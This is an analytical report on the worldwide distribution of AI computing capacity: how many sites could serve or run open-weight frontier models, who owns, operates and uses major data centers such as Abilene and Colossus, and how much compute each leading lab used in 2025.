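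Epoch AI already excludes some ordinary computing. At Amazon's New Albany site, it counts only about 44% of the IT power as serving leading AI chips, based on the types of machine Amazon rents out in the region. It does not exclude AI chips that an owner uses for advertising, because those chips could run a frontier model instead.

If every site used half its AI chips for other work and could not reassign them, a site would need 20,000 H100e to have 10,000 available. Only one of the 64 individually counted service-scale sites would fall below that threshold. The unlisted sites are smaller, so their number would fall from about 330 to 160, lowering the worldwide estimate to about 240. Only about half of the 42 very large sites would still have 100,000 H100e available. The estimate of 400 is therefore the number of sites with enough hardware to serve a frontier model, and considerably fewer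 could do so without interrupting other work.

H100e is also a weaker guide to useful service at sites with old chips. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, has about 447,000 v4 and v5 TPUs, which need 237 megawatts and total only 100,600 H100e. Google's building in Waltham Cross, near London, has more H100e from 133,000 newer TPUs and needs 88 megawatts. Most listed sites have recent chips, but unlisted sites are more likely to have old ones.

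### Other counts

No independent count uses the same cut-offs. *GPU Clusters*, an earlier catalogue by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, covered only 10 to 20% of capacity in March 2025, and it counted clusters instead of sites. SemiAnalysis tracks AI campuses separately, but its public ranking covers only the largest. Its order differs from Epoch AI's, though that is little evidence of how many smaller sites exist. Data Center Richness notes that SemiAnalysis ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus fourth, while Epoch AI expected it to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt.

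An estimate of 400 sites would be less than a third of the 1,360 hyperscale data centers Synergy counts, which is reasonable given how many of those data centers predate modern AI chips. This is a looser check because some of the 400 belong to neoclouds, which Synergy does not include, and one Epoch AI site can contain many of Synergy's data centers.

Microsoft's figures give more direct support for a number in the hundreds. Its newest data centers are large enough, on average, to be service-scale if they hold AI chips. Microsoft added 88 data centers in the year to June 2026. If a quarter of them hold AI chips and are on separate sites, Microsoft alone would have added 22 service-scale sites in a year. Yet Microsoft owns the chips at only four of the 55 smaller sites in Epoch AI's September data. Some of the 88 are probably buildings on campuses that Epoch AI already lists, but the worldwide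 total still seems unlikely to be close to the 80 or so sites in the database.

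## How many places could run a single copy

Roughly 20,000 places worldwide could run at least one copy of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of mid-2026, though anything from 5,000 to 50,000 would fit the evidence. Nobody has counted these places, so the estimate is based on chip sales, the share of chips that smaller owners hold, and an assumption about how many chips those owners keep in each place.

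A "place" here means one owner's servers at one address. Five companies with suitable servers in the same colocation building count as five places, because each can decide separately what to run.

### From chips to places

Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight B300s or on two H200 servers. At about 20 H100e per copy, the world's 36 million H100e could hold roughly 1.8 million copies. However, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

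Smaller owners mostly have Nvidia chips, since Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed for themselves through 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 60% of Nvidia capacity to the hyperscalers and smaller shares to CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese customers. Roughly a quarter belongs to everyone else. If that share still holds, and Nvidia still supplies about two thirds of the world's capacity, then:

smaller owners' capacity = 36 million × 0.66 × 0.25 ≈ 6 million H100e

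copies it could hold = 6 million ÷ 20 ≈ 300,000

This gives an upper limit of about 300,000 places, which would require every group of eight chips to be at a separate address. The limit would be about 20,000 if only H200s were counted. Epoch AI estimates that around 1.3 million H200s had shipped by the start of 2026, enough for 81,000 pairs of eight-chip servers, and a quarter of those pairs would belong to smaller owners.

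The real number of places must be far below 300,000, because most owners keep many servers together. Epoch AI thinks that even purchases by companies other than hyperscalers mostly go to commercial-scale data centers. Tesla, for example, reported training capacity equivalent to 120,000 H100s in September 2025.

Suppose that half of the 6 million H100e is at sites with less than 10,000. The half is a guess, but the estimate of 400 service-scale sites put about 7.8 million H100e, from all owners, below that cut-off. A much smaller share would be hard to reconcile with it. Suppose also that places ten times as large are a tenth as common, the same rule as for the larger sites. Then:

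places = K × (1/20 − 1/10,000) ≈ 24,000

K = 3 million ÷ ln(500) ≈ 480,000

The average place would have about 125 H100e, or six B300 servers. The headline figure is a little lower than 24,000 because some owners have only single H100 servers, which are too small to run Kimi K3.

| Change to the assumptions | Places |
|---|---|
| None | 24,000 |
| One sixth of the chips are at small sites | 8,000 |
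| All of the chips are at small sites | 48,000 |
| A copy needs 32 H100e, as it does on H100s | 16,000 |
| Places ten times as large are a third as common | 6,000 |
| Places ten times as large are a thirtieth as common | 51,000 |
| The model is Kimi K2.6, which fits in one H100 server | 53,000 |

The rule about sizes is the weakest part of the calculation, because no data exists to test it on holdings this small. Applying it to all the capacity missing from Epoch AI's site database would give about 100,000 places. That is probably too high, because it would put 12.5 million H100e at small sites, twice what the smaller owners have in total, and hyperscalers have little reason to run sites with only one server.

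The estimate leaves out China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers officially bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, and it estimates that smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025. If Chinese owners spread these chips as thinly as smaller owners elsewhere do, the number of places would rise by one fifth to three fifths. Hyperscalers' own locations would probably add a few thousand at most, since Microsoft has nearly 500 data centers and AWS has 124 zones.

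### Who owns the servers

Outside the hyperscalers, the most chips probably belong to neoclouds, small firms that rent out computing power. Epoch AI considers them the next most important group of owners, and its ownership estimates suggest they may hold a majority of the chips hyperscalers don't own. It says only that there are "at least dozens" of these firms.

Most of these firms are much smaller than CoreWeave, which has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If "larger" refers to computing capacity, the other 15 averaged less than 57,000 each and together had at most about a quarter of the 3.3 million H100e that smaller owners held at the time.

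Even so, rental firms can't account for most of the 20,000 places. A hundred firms with ten locations each would account for only 1,000. The rest would have to belong to companies, universities and public bodies with a few servers each, and the least is known about these owners.

Some government-backed capacity also belongs to rental firms. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects outside the United States that build up a country's own AI capacity, and these projects made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia says these customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. According to Epoch AI, governments usually champion the projects but corporations own them, and many of the owners are neoclouds.

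National laboratories own large machines, such as El Capitan, with far more capacity than one copy needs. AMD designed its MI300A chip mainly for scientific computing at places such as the US national laboratories. Epoch AI cautions that many GPU clusters do work unrelated to AI, and that some lack the networking for the most demanding AI jobs, though the networking limit matters little for a single copy.

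There is less evidence about universities. In March 2025, the minimum size for inclusion in Epoch AI's older catalogue was roughly 2,000 H100e, a hundred times what a copy of Kimi K3 needs, so the catalogue would have left out a university with a few modern servers.

Companies that resell access to open-weight models don't necessarily add to the number of places, because a reseller that rents chips from another firm uses servers already counted under that firm.

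New small facilities may add to the number of places that could run a single copy. The property consultancy Knight Frank (2026) reports that more operators are targeting inference sites of 1 to 10 megawatts near large cities. Filled with GB300s, such a site would have about 1,000 to 10,000 H100e, enough for 50 to 500 copies of Kimi K3. Nearly all of these sites would fall below the service-scale cut-off, so a count of large sites would miss this growth.

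### What data center operators report

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveys their owners and operators every year. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covers 801 of them. The question closest to whether they host AI was which applications were "driving the highest density deployments in your data center". Of the 648 who answered, 21% chose generative AI training and 21% chose generative AI inference. The figure for inference was 14% a year earlier. Respondents could choose more than one application, so between 21% and 42% chose at least one of these two. These figures would miss operators whose AI servers are not in their densest racks.

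In a separate survey from January and February 2025, Uptime Institute asked directly whether organizations "currently host applications which perform AI inference" or plan to. *AI Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025) reports that of 340 owners and operators, 32% said they did and another 45% planned to. For training, Uptime's *AI Training and Infrastructure Survey 2025* (2025) gives 30% out of 426. Uptime ran the survey again in February 2026, with 1,141 respondents of all kinds. Its *No single hosting model dominates AI training* (2026) says that more organizations now perform AI training, but only subscribers can see the percentages.

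Some organizations that run AI inference do so on chips located off their premises. Of 103 organizations that performed inference in early 2025, 46% ran most of it in their own central data centers, 34% in colocation facilities and 14% in the public cloud. Since 32% of respondents performed inference, these shares suggest that about a quarter of all respondents ran most of their AI inference on premises or in colocation.

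Many of those systems are probably far too small for a frontier model. "AI inference" includes programs that detect fraud or sort images, which may need only one chip. Among 81 organizations that trained AI in their own or colocated facilities, 67% used clusters of GPU servers, but 41% used unclustered GPU servers and 28% used clusters of ordinary servers with no AI chips. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

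Electricity is less of an obstacle. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, a server with eight B300s needs about 16 kilowatts. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) shows that 39% of operators had at least one rack of 20 kilowatts or more in spring 2026. Only 13% had one of 50 kilowatts or more, and a rack of 72 GB300s needs about 143 kilowatts. Many ordinary data centers could therefore power one copy of Kimi K3, but far fewer could power the rack systems that large services use.

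The survey can't give a world total, because it counts respondents, not data centers, and those respondents may not be typical. Companies with their own data centers made up 53% of the 2026 sample, and colocation providers 21%. As a rough check, 21% of the 13,525 entries in Data Center Map would be about 2,800 facilities. Planned facilities and duplicate entries inflate that figure, but one colocation building can contain many owners' servers, and a commercial directory probably misses many private facilities. Companies in the Uptime survey said that about 10% of their computing was in server rooms and closets that don't count as data centers. This is consistent with thousands of places, and gives some reason to doubt the upper end of the 5,000 to 50,000 range.

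### Why companies have a smaller share of AI chips than of data centers

Company-owned facilities account for 32% of all data center capacity, according to Synergy Research Group. Hyperscale companies account for 48%, including the space they lease, and the remaining colocation space accounts for 20%. Synergy tracks hyperscalers' facilities and more than 320 colocation companies, but it estimates the company-owned share from sales of data center hardware. These figures cover all kinds of computing, from payroll to video streaming.

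The share of AI chips at company-owned sites must be much lower. Smaller owners of Nvidia chips have about 17% of the world's AI capacity. If neoclouds own more than half of that, companies, universities and governments outside China have about 8% or less. The hyperscalers' lead is also larger in AI, where five companies have 71% of capacity. The 21 hyperscalers in Synergy's data have 48% of all data center capacity.

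Much of the difference comes from the age and purpose of company data centers. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 27% of respondents worked in a data center more than 15 years old, and 69% said their most common rack used less than 10 kilowatts. Business software such as databases was the most common reason for dense racks, at 59%.

Companies can also rent AI computing instead of buying it. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed 102 organizations in September 2026. Of the 62 that named a new AI platform they were considering, 31% named Google Cloud, 18% named a specialized AI cloud, and 8%, or five organizations, named their own GPU cluster.

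A survey that Cisco commissioned from the research firm Omdia seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence about companies in general. All 1,201 respondents were IT decision makers who already had custom-trained or fine-tuned models in use and had authority to buy data center equipment, which Cisco sells. Of these, 96% said their organizations take a hybrid approach to AI work, which usually means using both a cloud and their own facilities.

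Synergy reports that AI chips are now increasing capacity at company-owned sites after a long period of almost no growth. But it expects these sites' share of all capacity to fall to 19% by 2031, because hyperscalers are growing much faster.

Even a small share of AI chips can run a model in many places. One percent of the world's AI capacity is 360,000 H100e, enough for 18,000 servers that could each hold a copy of Kimi K3.

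### Whether only large data centers can run frontier models

A single copy of an open-weight frontier model can run outside a large data center. Eight B300s would cost between $240,000 and $400,000, at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip that Epoch AI's figures suggest. Many companies and university departments could afford that.

Renting makes the hardware available to even more people. Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $3 an hour for a B200 or B300 in 2025, so eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Renting the 32 H100s on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 would cost about $560,000 a year. Someone who needs a copy for one afternoon would pay a few hundred dollars at most. Many more people could therefore start a copy than there are places to run one, although a rental firm could refuse a customer or shut down the servers.

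A small installation can still be fast, because extra chips do little to speed up any one answer. But small owners pay more for each answer, mainly because their chips spend more time idle. Hyperscalers pay only about 5 to 10% less than neoclouds for the same Nvidia servers, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI cites. In the VentureBeat survey, 81% of organizations running AI in production said the GPUs they used were idle at least half the time. A server busy half the time costs about twice as much per answer as one that is always busy. A large public service can keep its chips busier by combining demand from many customers and time zones.

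One server also can't serve many people. Scaling the tests and estimates for Kimi K3 down to eight chips gives between 16 and about 200 agents at once, which might be enough for a team or a department, but not for a public service.

The claim is much closer to the truth for large numbers of copies. The roughly 400 service-scale sites have nearly four fifths of the world's AI capacity. Small sites belonging to smaller owners have about 3 million H100e in total, or 8% of world capacity, and Colossus 2 alone has half that much. Controls on a few hundred sites could therefore limit how many copies of a dangerous model ran at once, but preventing even a single copy from running would also require controls on thousands of small owners.

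For closed models, the claim holds mainly because the developers control the parameters. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but those are large companies too.

If someone stole or published the parameters of a closed model about the size of Kimi K3, the places that can run Kimi K3 could run it too, once someone had adapted the software. Other places would have spare chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

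## Owning, operating and using a site

At a large AI site, one company may own the land and building, another may own the chips, and a third may have lent the money for both. The models that run there may belong to an AI lab that owns neither the site nor the chips. Epoch AI uses "owner" for the company that holds the chips. This is usually the most helpful definition because that company decides who may run models on them, but several other parties can also shut the models down.

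### What each party can do

| Role | What it controls | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord or developer | Land, building and often the power connection | Refuse to renew a lease, or end it if the tenant breaks the terms |
| Facility operator | Electricity, cooling and physical access | Cut power to the machines |
| Chip owner | The AI chips, and usually the cloud software that runs on them | Close a customer's account, rent the chips to someone else, or remove them |
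| Lender or joint-venture partner | A claim on the building, the chips or the income | Seize assets after a default, or vote on major decisions |
| AI lab | The model's parameters | Stop the model, or move it to another site |

A company can be both a tenant and a supplier. A cloud company, for example, may rent a building, fill it with its own chips and rent those chips to a lab.

Using these powers may break a contract. An operator that cut off a paying tenant would probably owe damages, so in a commercial dispute the lease usually matters more than the ability to cut the power. That ability would matter more if a government ordered a site to stop running a dangerous model. Cutting the power or closing an account takes minutes, but moving chips takes much longer. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave once needed about three months to install new hardware and had cut that to weeks by late 2025.

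Only the lab can stop its model at many sites at once, and it may not be able to stop it at all of them. Epoch AI notes that when a cloud company sells access to a lab's model, the lab may have no operational control over the chips that run it. Stopping the model on those chips would probably also require the cloud company's cooperation.

### Abilene

A different company fills almost every role at the Stargate site in Abilene. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) named Crusoe as its development partner and said that the campus ran on Oracle's cloud and that OpenAI's work was already under way in the first building. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the hardware.

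Sources disagree about who operates the site. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Crusoe as both developer and operator, with OpenAI as the end customer through Oracle. Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* describes Crusoe as building and co-owning the site, with financing from Blue Owl and JPMorgan, then leasing it to Oracle to operate. Most likely, Crusoe runs the power and cooling while Oracle runs the computers. An unsigned company profile, Ithildin's *Crusoe Energy Systems*, supports that division. It also reports that Lancium owns the land and that Oracle has a 15-year lease, but both details need better confirmation.

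If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could rent the chips to another customer, but it would presumably still owe Crusoe rent. If Oracle stopped paying, Crusoe could try to end the lease, but it might then be left with a building designed for AI and no chips. Crusoe could physically turn off OpenAI's models, although its contract is with Oracle.

Adjacent sites can have the same developer but different companies controlling the computing. After OpenAI dropped its plan to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, Microsoft partnered with Crusoe, that site's developer, on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as both the owner and the user of the chips there.

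OpenAI doesn't own the hardware at any of the seven US Stargate sites, despite the branding. Based on announcements from 2025, Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own it in Milam County, Texas, and in Lordstown, Ohio, and Oracle to own it at the other five. The developers of Oracle's sites include Vantage, STACK Infrastructure and Related Digital. In Milam County, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building the site and will operate it, so one corporate group will hold most of the roles that at least three companies share in Abilene. Most of the sites had no working chips when Epoch AI described them, so the owners could still change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September 2026, still lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user.

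### New Carlisle and Colossus

Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus and its Trainium chips, and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the largest, because Amazon is widely reported to have built the campus for Anthropic. The evidence is weaker for Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi. At least one industry analyst says this site also serves Anthropic, and Epoch AI considers it likely, but less certain, that Anthropic is the only user there.

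Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, while Amazon invested another $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon's earlier $8 billion is converting to non-voting shares. Those shares give Amazon no say in which models Anthropic runs. Amazon also provides a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing capacity. Amazon's practical power over Anthropic comes from owning the chips and, to a lesser extent, from lending money.

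SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its own lab, SpaceXAI, was their only known user until SpaceX began renting out capacity in May 2026. According to SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total over three years, but the short notice period means only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time.

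Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e. That is nearly a quarter of the capacity Anthropic used at the end of 2025. SpaceX could take the site back in three months.

Colossus 2 is harder to divide among its users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX acquired in 2026. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month, and signed a $150 million monthly contract with the AI startup Reflection AI. Epoch AI presumes that Google's GPUs are Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e. None of these sources gives Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, but the prices allow a rough estimate. If Anthropic pays the same per H100e as Google:

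Anthropic's total = 280,000 × 1.25 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 380,000 H100e

Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 = 380,000 − 280,000 ≈ 100,000 H100e

The same method gives Reflection AI about 45,000 H100e. If all three contracts ran in full, SpaceXAI and Cursor would have about 1.05 million of the site's 1.475 million H100e. These estimates are speculative because the companies may pay quite different prices, and Google's contract depended on SpaceX delivering new chips. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, if SpaceX missed the September delivery date, Google could, after a one-month grace period, end the agreement or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

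Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, now rents capacity at a competitor's site for over $11 per chip-hour. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found prices of $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300 on long contracts. Rental prices have risen since then, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference, so Google is probably paying extra for capacity it can use quickly.

| Site | Building | Chips | Users | What remains uncertain |
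|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Crusoe and co-investors | Oracle | OpenAI | Who runs which parts of the facility |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic | Whether anyone else uses it |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | How long the agreement will last |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic and probably Google and Reflection AI | Each user's share |
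| Hyperion | Meta and partners | Meta (planned) | Meta (planned) | Which assets the partners will own |

### Joint ventures, leased chips and resale

A site can also have more than one owner. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or the developer may own part of it through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold particular assets and the debt on them. Some of xAI's data centers are owned this way, and Meta's Hyperion will be. Epoch AI still lists Meta as Hyperion's owner because it informally assigns ownership to the company that controls the computing. This helps identify whose models will run there, but Epoch AI warns against using its figures to value a company's assets.

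Lenders may have a claim on chips that a technology company owns, because the chips or the data center can serve as collateral. As long as the borrower pays, the lender has little influence over their daily use. After a default, lenders would probably want to keep the chips earning money, so the site would likely get a new customer.

Anthropic's lease of Google's TPUs separates the roles even further. In June 2026, Augment Pulse described a plan in which Apollo and Blackstone would arrange about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle would buy the TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The purchase has since gone ahead. Cape Fear Advisors put the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, with $29 billion guaranteed by Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google. The legal owner is a vehicle that runs no models, and Broadcom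 takes most of the loss if the payments stop and the chips sell for too little to cover the debt.

Epoch AI lists the cloud company Fluidstack as the chip owner at Lake Mariner, in New York State, and Anthropic as one of two users. If Lake Mariner is the New York site in the lease, the vehicle may own some of those chips, but no public document confirms that it is the same site.

Resale makes the final user harder to identify. At Vineland, New Jersey, the neocloud Nebius supplies computing capacity to Microsoft, which can use it for its own products or rent it out. Epoch AI lists similar arrangements at CoreWeave's Helios site and at Sines, Portugal, where the cloud company Nscale owns the chips. Microsoft is the direct customer in each case, but the models run there could belong to Microsoft, OpenAI or any of Microsoft's other cloud customers. Epoch AI believes Microsoft is the customer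 that made up 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's own Fairwater sites, but the share each uses is unknown. The owner and user labels also vary in reliability. In the data that Globaia republished, each label has a confidence rating, and xAI's small Atlanta site is one of those marked "confident" for both owner and user.

### How much capacity each lab uses

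Companies rank differently by the chips they use than by the chips they own. Epoch AI estimates the capacity available to five labs, including rented chips but excluding chips that a parent company uses for other work or rents to outsiders. "Use" here covers all chips available to a lab, even if some are idle.

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
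| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

These figures come from Epoch AI's documentation. Its launch article gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000. The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank with confidence. By the median estimates, Anthropic grew fastest, almost sixfold in a year, and SpaceXAI grew slowest, about threefold.

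The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this means IT power. It assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's capacity grew, allowing about three months for installation. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

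Anthropic hasn't published a comparable power figure. Epoch AI uses 1.4 gigawatts, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and allows for a larger error because the number comes from a competitor. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt:

Anthropic's capacity = 1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The chip mix has only a small effect on the estimate, which falls by 15% when Trainium2's share of the power rises from 20% to 80%. The power figure is a bigger concern, because it gives Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which could explain some of the gap, as could the fact that Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Site data also supports a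 total above a million H100e. New Carlisle had about 470,000 at the end of 2025, the Mississippi site had about 200,000, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

For Google DeepMind, the main difficulty is dividing up the parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which 69% was running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes business customers who use Google's own Gemini models, so some of it counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

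DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind's capacity = 5 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Epoch AI says the 35% and 57% figures involve considerable guesswork. It thinks DeepMind's share of Google's total could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Roughly half of Meta's working chips appear to support Meta Superintelligence Labs, but that share is based on analysts' estimates, and Meta hasn't published its own. Epoch AI adds only about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta rented, because Meta's large contracts with cloud companies had barely begun by the end of 2025.

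SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed the number of chips at Colossus. The two sites had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of another group of 110,000 GPUs was already running. Epoch AI also adds about 60,000 H100e for other sites and rented capacity.

The estimates are inconsistent in how they count chips that other companies use to serve a lab's models through their cloud services. Anthropic's total includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's capacity in 2025. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which could increase the total by as much as about 25%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be larger if both totals included all the chips that run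 each lab's models.

### Research and serving users

OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, with about 900,000 H100e for each. The main evidence for this split is that about $8 billion of its spending on computing went to research and development, including training. Epoch AI found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

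Anthropic also spent more on research and training than on serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which gives no exact split. The balance may have changed in 2026 as demand for Claude grew. Techopedia reported that when Anthropic began renting Colossus, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference" there. In the filing that Willison quotes, SpaceX said its own lab was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. One lab can therefore serve its customers from a site where another lab is training a model.

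How Google divides its computing capacity is much less clear. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of it went to DeepMind's training, presumably including other research. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half went to its cloud business, because only 10% would remain for Gemini's consumer products, advertising and everything else. Alphabet's accounts suggest a lower number. The company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, almost as much as OpenAI's entire research and development budget. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research, or about 60% of its estimated total. Epoch AI gives no such division for Meta or SpaceXAI.

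If the other labs resemble OpenAI, the five together used about 3 million H100e to serve users at the end of 2025. They could have served perhaps twice as many users if they had stopped all research and training.

### The labs' share of world capacity

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming one quarter between sale and use. On those figures the five labs used 38% of the working capacity.

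A longer delay before chips start running would raise the labs' share. With a delay of two quarters, the world would have had only about 12 million working H100e. The estimates for Google and Meta would also fall, because they depend on how many of their chips were running. The five labs would have had about 5.7 million, or 47%. Including the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add up to five percentage points. Epoch AI's conclusion that the leading labs used less than half is therefore probably right, but it could be wrong if the delay was long enough.

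Epoch AI does not fully break down the other half. It lists smaller AI developers and companies that run open-weight models as likely users, and image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems as likely uses. The five labs are all American. Epoch AI believes they had the most capacity, but the total leaves out leading Chinese labs and the internal AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon.

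OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs without a large parent company, have been taking a growing share. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had 15 to 20% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. It cited outside forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At around 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that would be 10 to 12 million H100e between them, or about 30% of the 36 million now running worldwide. The forecasts are more than six months old, and nobody has yet published a comparable estimate of the labs' actual capacity.

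Spending, at least, is evidence of rapid growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. That is about $9 billion, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

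In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs with a 20% share that grow a third faster than the rest of the industry would have about 80% within five years. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. Once the labs used most of the chips, they could not keep growing that much faster than the chip supply.

### Labs as tenants and chip buyers

Anthropic still owned very little hardware in mid-2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Even if all of that had gone to B300s at $30,000 each, it would have bought about 16,000 chips, the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

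Many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The minimum payments are $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, though the money is due only as the companies deliver the capacity. By contrast, Anthropic can leave the Colossus agreement after 90 days. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell, Anthropic might still control a lot of capacity it no longer needed.

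Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary widely. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives a lower total than EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which counts all purchase and lease obligations in a later version of the filing. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Neither total measures how many chips Anthropic can use today, because most of the capacity does not exist yet.

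But Anthropic is starting to take on other roles. Forlini reports that it plans to set up its own data centers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom among the commitments in a draft of the filing. Some of these purchases may turn into leases, as happened with the $35 billion vehicle. Cape Fear Advisors also count a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, which the developer TeraWulf is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic's chip leases last about a quarter as long as its longest power contracts. At a site like the one in Kentucky, a lab could change its chips, and the company that legally owns them, several times while remaining the tenant.

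OpenAI is also moving from renting cloud computing to leasing data centers directly. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), about as much power as all seven Stargate sites were due to have in April. In December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI might install about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data center it will lease from SB Energy. If the deal goes ahead and OpenAI buys the chips itself, it would both own and use them, with SB Energy as the landlord, and would no longer need a cloud company's permission to run its models there.

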